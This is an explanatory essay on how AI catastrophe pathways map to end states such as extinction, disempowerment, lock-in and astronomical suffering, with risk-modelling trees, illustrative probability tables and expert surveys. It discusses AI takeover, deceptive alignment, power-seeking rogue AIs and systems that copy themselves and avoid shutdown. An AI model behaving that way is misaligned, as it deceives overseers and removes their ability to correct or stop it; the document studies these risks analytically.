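In practice, reducing extinction risk may not conflict with reducing the risk of astronomical suffering. Preventing a major war between AI-armed states, for example, would reduce both. Sotala and Gloor recommend looking for measures that reduce one risk without increasing the other, so that people who disagree about the value of the future can still work together.

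### AI that almost shares our values

The **near-miss argument** is a reason to doubt that research on aligning AI with human values is one of those measures. Brian Tomasik notes on the website Reducing Suffering that most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering. An AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips has no reason to cause pain unless pain helps it make them. But to give a system human values, its makers have to make it care about minds and how they feel. If they get a detail wrong, the system may fill the universe with minds that suffer.

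Tomasik describes two versions. In "SignFlip", engineers tell an AI system to maximise V, a perfect measure of human values, but an error changes the sign. The system maximises −V and creates the worst world it can. In "MisconfiguredMinds", engineers ask the system to create as many happy creatures as possible, but its concept of happiness is slightly wrong, and it creates minds with severe depression or anxiety. The suffering would be less intense than under SignFlip because it is not the system's goal, but it could still spread across the cosmos.

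DiGiovanni describes a sign error at OpenAI, where researchers meant to train a language model to avoid outputs that people rated poorly, but a bug trained it to produce them. Flawed values could also come from history if a system learned human values from the past and gave some old ideas too much weight. Sotala and Gloor give the example of some Victorians who opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause "improper" dreams.

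The argument implies that more alignment research is not always safer. A near miss requires an attempt to aim at human values that partly fails, so there is no risk of one with no alignment research or with perfect research. The risk is highest somewhere in between, and whether further work raises or lowers it depends on how far the research has already come.

Tomasik also gives a rough calculation for people who mainly want to reduce suffering. Suppose the future will by default contain only a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. Teaching AI systems to oppose suffering can prevent at most that millionth, whereas a sign flip would produce the full possible amount. If the chance of a flip is more than one in a million, teaching them this does more harm than good on average.

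That conclusion depends heavily on the one-in-a-million figure, which is only an illustration. It also assumes that the system could reach the worst possible state and that its makers would miss the mistake until it was too late to correct. Tomasik notes that engineers can guard against sign errors with error-correcting memory, routine checks and separate teams that each specify the goal. The OpenAI bug shows that such an error can get into training, but not that it could survive in a system powerful enough to transform a galaxy.

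Avoiding a near miss does not guarantee avoiding suffering. A paperclip maximiser might simulate people in agony if that helped it plan, while a system that had nearly learned human values might at least know to avoid torture. Tomasik does not claim to know which is worse overall. The near-miss argument therefore supports specific precautions better than it supports doing less alignment research. For example, Yudkowsky has proposed never giving an AI system a complete description of human values, so that reversing its goal would not make it pursue anything worse than death. The drawback is that the system could not aim for the best futures either.

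### How moral views rank the end states

The ranking can change depending on which of three moral views is used. A **total view** adds up the well-being in all lives, present and future, so it counts the happy lives that extinction would prevent. A **suffering-focused view** gives much more weight to preventing severe suffering than to creating happiness. A view **centred on people now alive** considers only what happens to those people. The table shows which of two outcomes is worse under each view. "Empty extinction" means that everyone dies and nothing that can feel remains.

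| Outcomes compared | Total view | Suffering-focused view | People now alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless torment for everyone, including people now alive, or empty extinction | Torment | Torment | Torment |
| Empty extinction, or a good future with no serious suffering | Extinction, by far | Extinction, mainly for the suffering it causes | Extinction, by far |
| A vast happy future in which a tiny fraction suffers terribly, or empty extinction | Extinction | The future with suffering | Extinction, if the victims are not yet born |
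| A future with more misery than happiness, in which people now alive do well, or empty extinction | The miserable future | The miserable future | Extinction |
| Comfortable disempowerment for a small human population, or extinction followed by countless happy AI systems | Disempowerment | Whichever contains more suffering | Extinction, by far |

Only the first two comparisons have the same result on all three views. The first is plausible even without a theory, since many people think some fates are worse than death. Sotala and Gloor cite a survey of seriously ill hospital patients, most of whom said that being unable to get out of bed or needing a feeding tube to live would be worse than death. But they were judging these conditions in advance, and people sometimes adapt better than they expect.

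The third comparison, the trade-off with extinction, reverses once suffering has enough weight. The fourth depends on whose misery counts. Many people who put existing people first still think it is wrong to create a miserable life, but not wrong to fail to create a happy one. If they add this principle, they may agree with the other two views that the miserable future is worse.

In the fifth comparison, the total view conflicts most sharply with the interests of people now alive. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AI systems. The total view supports that trade only if AI systems can be happy. If they feel nothing, the extinction in the table leaves an empty future, and a small population with good lives would be better.

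Lock-in has no fixed position on any of these views, because its value depends on what becomes permanent. A regime that kept humanity comfortable on Earth but forbade anyone to settle space would be a terrible waste on the total view. Someone with a suffering-focused view might welcome it because it limits how bad things could get, and people alive today might hardly notice.

Even purely selfish people have some reason to care about s-risks. *AI Doomers Should Raise Hell* considers older leaders who race ahead with AI in the hope that it will let them live forever. A technology that can extend life indefinitely can also extend torment, so these leaders have much more to lose than their few remaining years. The gamble may still look attractive to them if they think only about the risk of death, because they expect to die soon anyway.

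DiGiovanni suggests that reducing s-risks is a fairly safe priority for people who are unsure which view is right, since most moral views agree that severe suffering is bad but disagree about what is good. MacAskill has argued for preventing extinction first, so that humanity survives to think the question through. DiGiovanni answers that survival is not enough, because the survivors must also be able to act on their conclusions. They could not do so if AI systems had disempowered them, and it would be difficult if they had already settled star systems too far apart for them to coordinate.

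## How do end states and pathways map onto each other?

Several pathways can lead to the same end state, and one pathway can lead to several end states, or to none if people recover. Martin, for example, describes how people might use AI that works exactly as they intend to wage a war that kills everyone, or to run a totalitarian state that never falls. Anyone who wants to estimate or prevent a particular end state therefore has to keep track of both the cause of a catastrophe and how it ends.

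### What pathway-first schemes sort by

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) use four categories, which Chin lists as malicious use, AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. In malicious use, somebody wants to do harm. In a race, competition pushes companies or states to release systems before they are safe. Organisational risks come from careless or badly run developers, and rogue AIs are systems that pursue flawed goals, drift from their original goals, or seek power. One catastrophe could involve all four. A company in a race might skip its security checks, and criminals might then steal its model, remove the safeguards and lose control of it. The categories are contributing causes more than separate pathways, so adding up a probability for each would count some catastrophes several times.

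Critch and Russell sort by accountability, which also depends on whether anyone acted deliberately. Besides "diffusion of responsibility" and "bigger than expected", their types include "worse than expected", "willful indifference", and weaponisation by criminals or by states. Suppose an engineer had warned the freight company's directors in the tenth year that soon nobody would be able to switch the system off, and they had carried on because profits were rising. The end state would be the same, but the catastrophe would now count as willful indifference. A court would care about the warning, even though it would make no difference to what people could still do about their situation.

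Grey and Segerie classify risks by who or what is primarily responsible. Misuse risks come from people who intend harm, misalignment risks from AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, and systemic risks from the way AI fits into economies and governments, where no single actor intends the result. Hendrycks and colleagues treat racing as its own category, but Grey and Segerie count it as one of five "risk amplifiers" that make all the other risks worse, along with accidents, indifference, failures of collective action and unpredictability. They rate severity on a separate scale, so each risk is classified by both responsibility and severity.

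Grey and Segerie's causes still include a few end states. They list value lock-in as a systemic risk, next to mass unemployment and the erosion of shared knowledge. That category fits a society that drifts into a fixed morality without anyone planning it, but a dictator using AI to fix his creed forever would be a case of misuse. They accept that many risks combine several causes, and say they chose their categories for the sake of explanation.

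### Sudden and accumulating catastrophes

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) sorts pathways by how the damage builds up. On the **decisive** hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event with a single source, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, spreads quickly through almost every system that society depends on and ends humanity or permanently ruins its potential. On the **accumulative** hypothesis, many smaller disruptions from different sources weaken society over the years until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Each disruption damages a particular part of society, which makes the other parts more fragile.

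Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative pathway with a story set in 2040 called "the perfect storm MISTER", after the initials of its elements: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. AI-generated fakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Household devices are full of security holes. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. None of this threatens human survival by itself. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, years of disinformation make it harder to restore order, governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

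Kasirzadeh considers the objection that humanity has survived the collapse of many civilisations, and replies that the modern world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. This explains why a collapse might be worldwide, but not why it would be permanent, and COVID-19 is also an example of recovery. By Sienicki and Sienicki's standard, someone still has to show why the survivors of 2040 could not repair their power grids and rebuild. Kasirzadeh also grants that researchers have yet to build good models of how such disruptions reinforce one another, or to find out which early signs would warn of a collapse.

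Neither hypothesis quite fits the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. It builds up slowly but needs no shock or collapse, because production can keep rising while people lose their influence over it. Slow accumulation, like a sudden takeover, can therefore end either in ruin or with people living comfortably but without power.

To state the decisive view, Kasirzadeh quotes Ord's remark that an existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". But the 2040 story also has such a moment, when the damage becomes irreversible. The two hypotheses differ in how much of the cause comes before that moment.

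This difference matters for prevention. Kasirzadeh recommends central oversight of advanced AI development against decisive risks, with international monitoring similar to that for nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, Kasirzadeh recommends a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. Governments could do both, but a planner who knew only that the end state to avoid was "collapse" could not tell which was more urgent.

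### When a list mixes causes with outcomes

Many lists follow neither principle consistently. Sam Clarke's *Classifying sources of AI x-risk* (2022), a forum post that Clarke describes as a quick attempt, includes these sources of existential risk:

- misaligned AI that seeks power
- AI-enabled dystopia
- technology developed with AI that causes extinction or unrecoverable collapse
- conflict and bad information, which AI makes worse and which weaken humanity's defences against other risks
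- s-risks from conflict between powerful AI systems

Power-seeking is a cause, dystopia is an outcome, and the last entry combines a cause with an outcome. As a result, wars that start the same way can fall into different categories. A war that only damages trust and cooperation between countries is a factor that makes other risks worse, but Clarke moves a war that kills everyone to the entry on extinction. A misaligned AI system that ruled over human survivors would fit under both power-seeking and dystopia.

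One commenter thought "AI-enabled dystopia" was broad enough to cover nearly everything on the chart, and suggested "long-term AI misuse" instead. The list would then classify more consistently by cause, but the new label would fit only some of the dystopias Clarke has in mind. Stable totalitarianism involves misuse, but misuse isn't necessary for "value erosion", in which competition leaves people powerless although they never explicitly lose control to AI, or for a "lame" future, in which people lock in mediocre values or voting systems.

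A list that mixes causes and outcomes can still prompt good discussion, because each entry is a worry that somebody has. But it works badly for adding up probabilities or checking for gaps. Those tasks require separate axes for causes and outcomes, and a way to link the two.

### Fault trees, event trees and bow-ties

Safety engineers use fault trees and event trees to map pathways to end states. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the first large-scale use of these diagrams to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure was the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The engineers broke a reactor accident down into smaller events, estimated the probability of each, and combined the results.

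A **fault tree** works backwards from an unwanted outcome to the events that could produce it, and joins those events with gates. An AND gate means all the events must happen, and an OR gate means any one is enough. For the freight company, the top outcome might be "people permanently lose control of the economy". An AND gate below it could join three conditions: the system has the wrong goal, it controls essential supplies, and nobody can run those supplies by hand. Below "it controls essential supplies", an OR gate could join the ways of gaining control, such as buying the warehouses, winning government contracts or hacking into rivals.

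Engineers use the term **minimal cut set** for a smallest combination of failures that produces the outcome at the top. This example has three, one for each way of gaining control. A ban on buying warehouses would remove only one of them, while training people to run the warehouses by hand would remove all three.

An **event tree** works forwards from a single failure. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, give the example of a developer that releases a model able to create very convincing phishing schemes, without sufficient safeguards. Does anyone adapt it for attacks? If so, do existing defences detect them? If not, do the attackers compromise critical infrastructure? Each answer opens a new branch, and the branches end in outcomes that range from minor disruption to a widespread power failure. The probability of an outcome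 is the product of the probabilities along its branch. If the three bad answers had chances of 50%, 20% and 10% (invented figures), the worst outcome would have a probability of

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1%.

Each of these figures has to be the probability of that step given that the earlier steps have happened. Touzet and colleagues complain that published estimates of AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies, and the error can be large. For example, if three safeguards each fail half the time for unrelated reasons, all three fail together one time in eight, but if they all fail whenever the developer is in a hurry, which is half the time, they fail together half the time.

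A **bow-tie diagram** places a central event between a fault tree of its causes, on the left, and an event tree of its consequences, on the right. In Touzet and colleagues' example, the central event is that humans lose effective control over a powerful AI agent. The causes include deceptive alignment, in which a system only appears to share its makers' aims, and the barriers against them include tests for odd behaviour and limits on computing power. The consequences include the agent acquiring new resources, and the barriers there include an internationally coordinated shutdown. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) used the same diagram to interview developers of AI agents. Each developer put a risk they had tried to reduce in the middle, then filled in its causes, its consequences and the controls on either side.

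People might regain control of an AI agent after losing it, so loss of control is not yet an end state. It therefore fits well at the centre of a diagram that joins pathways on the left to end states on the right. Touzet and colleagues finish their list of consequences with "global catastrophic impact", which is too vague to identify an end state. If an analyst split it into extinction, disempowerment and recovery, they could distinguish barriers by the outcomes they lead to. A working shutdown could bring about recovery, whereas a shelter might only turn extinction into disempowerment.

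These tools suit reactors better than they suit AI, because classical risk assessment assumes that engineers can list in advance the ways a system might fail. Jackson and colleagues point out that large language models work in open-ended settings, can fail in ways that hide the error, and make decisions in ways that are hard to inspect. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) tries to address this by tracing pathways forwards from features of the AI system and backwards from harms to society, so that each search may catch what the other missed. The method gives bands of risk instead of exact probabilities and requires assessors to record their assumptions.

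### A worked example

A table can summarise many such trees, with a row for each pathway and a column for each end state. All the numbers below are invented. The pathways are assumed to exclude one another, so the rows can be added up. Permanent human dictatorships appear only under lock-in, although they also disempower nearly everybody.

| Pathway | Chance of pathway | Extinction | Disempowerment | Lock-in | No end state |
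|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover | 10% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Human seizure of power | 6% | 0 | 0 | 3% | 3% |
| Gradual delegation to AI | 8% | 0 | 2% | 0 | 6% |
| AI-assisted pandemic | 2% | 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 1.9% |
| Total | 26% | 2.6% | 9.5% | 3% | 10.9% |

Each cell is the chance of the pathway multiplied by the share of its cases that reach that end state. A quarter of takeovers end in extinction, in line with Greenblatt's estimate, and the rest end in disempowerment. Half of human seizures of power become permanent. A quarter of gradual delegations end in disempowerment, and in the rest people take back control in time. One pandemic in twenty kills everyone. The chance of reaching any of the three end states is 15.1%, compared with a 26% chance that one of the pathways occurs.

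The next table shows what happens if somebody halves the chance of one pathway and leaves everything else alone.

| Pathway halved | Extinction | Disempowerment | Lock-in | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6% | 9.5% | 3% | 15.1% |
| Misaligned AI takeover | 1.35% | 5.75% | 3% | 10.1% |
| Human seizure of power | 2.6% | 9.5% | 1.5% | 13.6% |
| Gradual delegation to AI | 2.6% | 8.5% | 3% | 14.1% |
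| AI-assisted pandemic | 2.55% | 9.5% | 3% | 15.05% |

In this table, preventing takeovers does the most good, and it lowers two columns. Gradual delegation is more likely than a human seizure of power, but halving its probability achieves less because people recover from it more often. Halving the risk of a pandemic hardly changes the totals, although it would prevent half of the pandemics from which humanity recovers, some of which might kill hundreds of millions of people. The table does not measure severity, which a government would be wrong to ignore.

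A measure can also change how a pathway ends instead of how likely it is. Suppose a measure halved the share of takeovers in which everyone dies, from a quarter to an eighth. Extinction would fall to 1.35%, the same as when takeovers become half as likely. But the survivors would still be powerless, so disempowerment would rise to 10.75% and the total would stay at 15.1%. Anyone who looked only at the extinction column would think the two measures were equally good.

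In reality, the rows are not independent. If the work that halved the chance of a takeover also made coups more tempting, raising the chance of a human seizure of power from 6% to 9%, lock-in would rise to 4.5% and the total would be 11.6% instead of 10.1%. The pathways may also overlap. A society that has handed most decisions to AI is easier for an AI system to take over, and the analyst needs a rule for these cases, such as counting the catastrophe under whichever event finally made recovery impossible.

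There is no column for astronomical suffering because it could occur in any of these worlds, including the 74% of futures in which none of the four pathways happens. Another column would count the same futures twice. The analyst can instead ask how likely vast suffering is within each kind of future. Suppose that it occurs in 5% of takeovers, 10% of permanent dictatorships and 1% of everything else. Its total probability is then

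0.05 × 10% + 0.10 × 3% + 0.01 × 87% = 0.5% + 0.3% + 0.87% = 1.67%.

More than half of that risk comes from futures with neither a takeover nor a permanent dictatorship, and most of those futures reach none of the three end states.

### What 272 experts estimated

Real estimates are rarely in a form that could fill such a table. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks, using the categories that Slattery, Saeri and colleagues had drawn from earlier classifications. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three. Experts estimated only the risks in their own fields, so each estimate is based on answers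 from between 34 and 163 people.

For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. In terms of deaths, "negligible" and "minor" mean none, "substantial" means 1 to 99, "severe" means up to a million, and "catastrophic" means more than a million. The estimates cover the five years to late 2030. Each expert made them once for "business as usual", with no additional measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

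Under business as usual, the average estimate for catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The table gives the five with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Average severity, out of 5 | Chance of catastrophic harm (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
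| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%. Three of them are in the table, and the other two are environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). The estimate for misaligned AI fell by 8 percentage points to 9%, and no risk fell below 5%. The experts considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, but assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

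These figures are averages of personal judgements, and Saeri and colleagues give reasons why they may be too high. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and specialists often assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. "Pragmatic mitigations" was also a deliberately brief description, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

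The figures also can't be added together, since 18 risks of at least 10% would come to at least 180%. The categories overlap. For example, an attack with a biological weapon that AI helped to design could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, and competition between developers might have contributed to it. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the chance that at least one catastrophe happens. If the estimates are right, that chance is at least 21.5%, the highest single estimate, but how much higher depends on how far the risks overlap.

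The University of Queensland's press release *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) sums up the result as at least a 10% chance of more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. A financial loss of that size is enough on its own, so the study does not imply a 10% chance of more than a million deaths.

The top level of the scale combines very different outcomes. Like some legal thresholds, it relies partly on deaths and money, but it also includes an existential threat to humanity, global ecological collapse and "authoritarian lock-in". A cyberattack that cost $150 billion and was over within a month would therefore rank alongside human extinction. Saeri and colleagues doubt that all the entries belong together, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to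 one million. They are probably right that one million is too low, but a larger number would only partly solve the problem, because a death toll doesn't measure how long a regime lasts. The scale does recognise permanence in one place, where it rates the breakdown of democratic institutions and an authoritarian takeover as "severe", and only lock-in or a global collapse of democracy as "catastrophic".

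For this reason, the survey cannot provide the numbers for a table of pathways and end states. The 18% for power centralisation might consist mostly of permanent rule by a few people, or mostly of economic losses that a later government could reverse. To find out, researchers would have to ask about each end state separately for every risk.

The scale also has no measure for harm to AI systems, although one of the 24 risks was the mistreatment of AI that might be sentient. Its ten kinds of harm all concern people, their property and institutions, or the environment. Experts were told to adapt the entries for human and civil rights to AI, which many found difficult. Saeri and colleagues left the AI mistreatment risk out of their main charts and warned readers not to take its low ratings to mean it is unimportant. The scale's five levels could not capture one expert's full answer. That expert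 was more than 99.999% confident that the risk would come to nothing, but added that if AI systems could suffer, people might instantly cause far more suffering than all factory farming ever has.

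## How much do risk estimates depend on the end state named?

Estimates of AI risk depend heavily on the end state, and the same person can give 20% for one outcome and 46% for another without contradicting themselves. Estimates also depend on the deadline, the question's wording, and its assumptions about AI progress and safety efforts. Comparing two people's figures for "AI risk" may therefore not show whether they agree, because they may have different futures in mind.

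### Why overlapping outcomes cannot be added

If two outcomes can happen together, adding their probabilities counts some futures twice. The correct total is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B),

and the last term is zero only if A and B exclude each other. Someone who doesn't know the overlap can still set limits, because the total is at least the larger of the two figures and at most their sum. If the chance of disempowerment is 12% and the chance of a permanent dictatorship is 8%, for example, the total lies between 12% and 20%. The 24 risks in Saeri and colleagues' survey have no simple total for the same reason.

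In 2023, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published separate guesses for different end states. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, made up of a 15% chance that AI systems built by humans take over and a 7% chance that those systems don't, but build smarter ones that eventually do. He put the chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI (AI that makes human labour obsolete) at 20%. Takeovers account for 11 points of that, and other causes, such as a more destructive war, for 9. He gave a further 15% to other ways of ruining the future for good, such as creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments.

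Adding 22%, 20% and 15% gives 57%, but this double-counts the takeovers that kill most people. Subtracting the 11 points for those takeovers gives Christiano's total, a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly ruins its future within ten years of powerful AI. Each future appears only once in the table.

| | Most humans die | Most humans survive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 11% | 11% | 22% |
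| Mass death without a takeover | 9% | 0 | 9% |
| Other irreversible failure | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Total | 20% | 26% | 46% |

Christiano puts the chance of a bad future at 46% and the chance that most people die at 20%, so most people survive in more than half of his bad futures. A reader given only the 20% figure would miss those futures. Mistaking the 46% for the chance of mass death would more than double his estimate of it.

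None of these figures is the chance of extinction. By "most humans" Christiano meant more than half, so billions of people could still be alive. He called the 9% "extinction" when he added up the 46%, and later explained that he had loosely assumed mass death and extinction were about equally likely in those cases. If humanity recovered from a third of the disasters in that 9%, the total would fall to 43%. The total also counts every takeover as an irreversible loss, although Christiano says a takeover need not kill anyone and might not even lead to a terrible future.

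Assumptions about prevention make an even larger difference. Christiano estimated a 15% chance of a takeover by human-built systems given realistic efforts to avoid one, and about 50% with no such effort. He also warned that he might say 50% on one day and 33% or 66% on another, so how his outcomes overlap is more informative than the exact numbers. One reader replied with similar guesses, including 24% for a takeover, but assigned 33% to futures that fit none of the categories.

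### A later warning about takeover

By November 2026, Christiano expected the danger much sooner. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. He found it hard to say what "high" meant, but called the risk "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers take no precautions that would slow them down. Christiano had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking as a private citizen, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026).

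Christiano's earlier estimate of 22% covered takeovers at any time and allowed for realistic efforts to prevent them, while his later estimate of 50% covers only three years and assumes development at full speed. He has clearly become more worried about the near future, but the difference between these estimates doesn't show how much more.

Christiano described an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems "call the shots" and a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as a person trying to stop the US military. He treated deaths as a separate question, and thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover or soon afterwards. If half of takeovers still killed most people, as in his 2023 figures, a 50% chance of takeover would mean a 25% chance that most people die in one.

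Christiano also told his audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. The most likely cause of death can still have a probability below 50%. If someone had a 30% chance of dying in an AI accident, a 25% chance of dying of heart disease and a 20% chance of dying of cancer, an AI accident would be the most likely cause, but the person would still probably die of something else.

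### The same forecasters on different outcomes

Asking the same people about several outcomes with the same deadline shows most clearly how much risk estimates depend on the outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in a 2022 tournament of specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. It asked them how likely AI was to kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and how likely AI was to cause extinction, which it defined as fewer than 5,000 people remaining.

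| Group and deadline | More than 10% of humanity dies | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, by 2030 | 0.35% | 0.02% |
| AI experts, by 2100 | 12% | 3% |
| Superforecasters, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| Superforecasters, by 2100 | 2.13% | 0.38% |

These figures are medians, the middle answers in each group. For 2100, the experts considered the lesser catastrophe four times as likely as extinction, and the superforecasters considered it between five and six times as likely. For 2030, the ratios were about 18 for the experts and 100 for the superforecasters, so no fixed ratio converts an estimate for mass death into one for extinction. The groups also disagreed, so the choice of outcome explains only part of the spread in published estimates.

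The Forecasting Research Institute asked a newer panel similar questions in May and June 2026 and reported the answers in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave 70%, and members of the public gave 35%. For each of two scenarios, the experts also estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work.

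| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Even with rapid progress, the experts considered the larger catastrophe by 2050 less than a tenth as likely as the smaller event. The headline "experts expect an AI catastrophe by 2050" would be true only if "catastrophe" meant the smaller event.

The estimates in the table also depend on the deadline. With rapid progress, the estimate for the same outcome is ten times as high for 2100 as for 2030. The assumption about progress multiplies the estimate by five for 2050 and 2100, and by more than twelve for 2030.

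Forecasters also have to decide which catastrophes to blame on AI. In the rapid scenario, the median estimate for a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2100 was 15%, compared with 10% for one related to AI. Some forecasters argued that AI was becoming so involved in every possible catastrophe that it would be hard to imagine one without it. Others thought causes unrelated to AI were substantial risks too. Asking only whether more than 10% of humanity will die, whatever the cause, avoids this dispute.

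However, both of the panel's questions measure severity, and neither names an end state. The answers show how much the estimates change with the size of the harm, but not how likely the experts consider disempowerment or lock-in.

### Sceptics and concerned forecasters

The institute also tried to find out why people disagree so much about AI risk, in a project that Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all specialists, recruited through the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism community. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read, made forecasts and argued. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant 31.

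The sceptics and the concerned participants hardly changed each other's estimates. When the project began, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, and both gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. Little of the gap is therefore explained by the groups misunderstanding each other or by doubts about whether powerful AI would arrive.

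The participants came closer together when the researchers asked about a different set of outcomes over a longer period.

| Outcome and deadline | Sceptics | Concerned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | About 20 points |
| More than 60% of humans die within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% | 31 points |
| Any of a wider set of bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 10 points |

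The wider set included extinction caused by AI systems, deliberately or by accident, or by people misusing AI. It also included a 50% fall in population caused by misalignment, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10 caused by misalignment, accidents or misuse. Rosenberg and colleagues worded these outcomes to be mutually exclusive, so a participant could add up the probabilities without double-counting.

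The last row changes both the outcome and the deadline, so readers can't tell from its figures how much either change alone would have narrowed the gap. Asking about either a wider set of outcomes by 2100 or the original catastrophe over a thousand years would have helped to separate the two effects.

The second row keeps the 2100 deadline but replaces existential catastrophe with mass death. The sceptics' estimate rises about eightfold, but the gap in percentage points grows, so naming a less extreme outcome doesn't necessarily bring the groups' estimates closer. Timing seems to matter a good deal, since the concerned group placed most of its risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs more evenly over the thousand years. The median date given for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. Not every participant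 would consider this displacement bad, since it could include people choosing to rely on AI systems that served them well.

The definition of existential catastrophe was also unusually narrow. It required extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which, for at least a million years, either the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million. The freight company's world would not count, because its economy is thriving even though its people are powerless. Most permanent dictatorships would not count either.

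One commenter objected that this definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes they expected from AI takeover. They thought a takeover would probably lead to a growing economy and that whoever held power would probably keep some humans alive. On that view, someone who put the chance of an existential catastrophe from takeover at 20% would have to answer 5% under the study's definition.

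The researchers replied that they had wanted to stay closer to Ord's definition, but could not find satisfactory tests for an unrecoverable dystopia or the loss of humanity's potential. Their advisers on the concerned side had thought that extinction and collapse would cover enough of the risk. Forecasters need questions whose answers somebody can eventually check, and it is much easier to count people or measure an economy than to decide whether humanity has lost its influence for good. Even the wider set of outcomes leaves out comfortable disempowerment, since contented people with no power would score above 4 out of 10.

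Participants also looked for events before 2030 that might settle their disagreement. One of the most useful was evaluators finding that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning whether this had happened would, on average, close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant. The groups disagreed about much longer-term questions, including whether it would remain difficult for an advanced AI system to kill everyone and how well society would respond to danger.

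### One figure for two end states

The best-known survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, combines extinction and disempowerment in a single question. It reports answers that 2,778 researchers gave in October 2023. AI has changed so much since then that the results are best read as a record of what researchers thought at the time.

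Each respondent received one of three versions of the question. All three versions asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differed in the cause or the deadline.

| Cause and deadline in the question | Median | Share answering at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances", no deadline | 5% | 47% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems", no deadline | 10% | 51% |
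| "Future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | 5% | 41% |

The second version's median estimate was twice as high as the first's, though it should have been no higher, because losing control of AI systems is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to these outcomes. The researchers assigned the versions at random, so the wording probably explains the difference. Naming a specific cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. A seemingly small change in wording can therefore shift an estimate as much as some changes of end state do.

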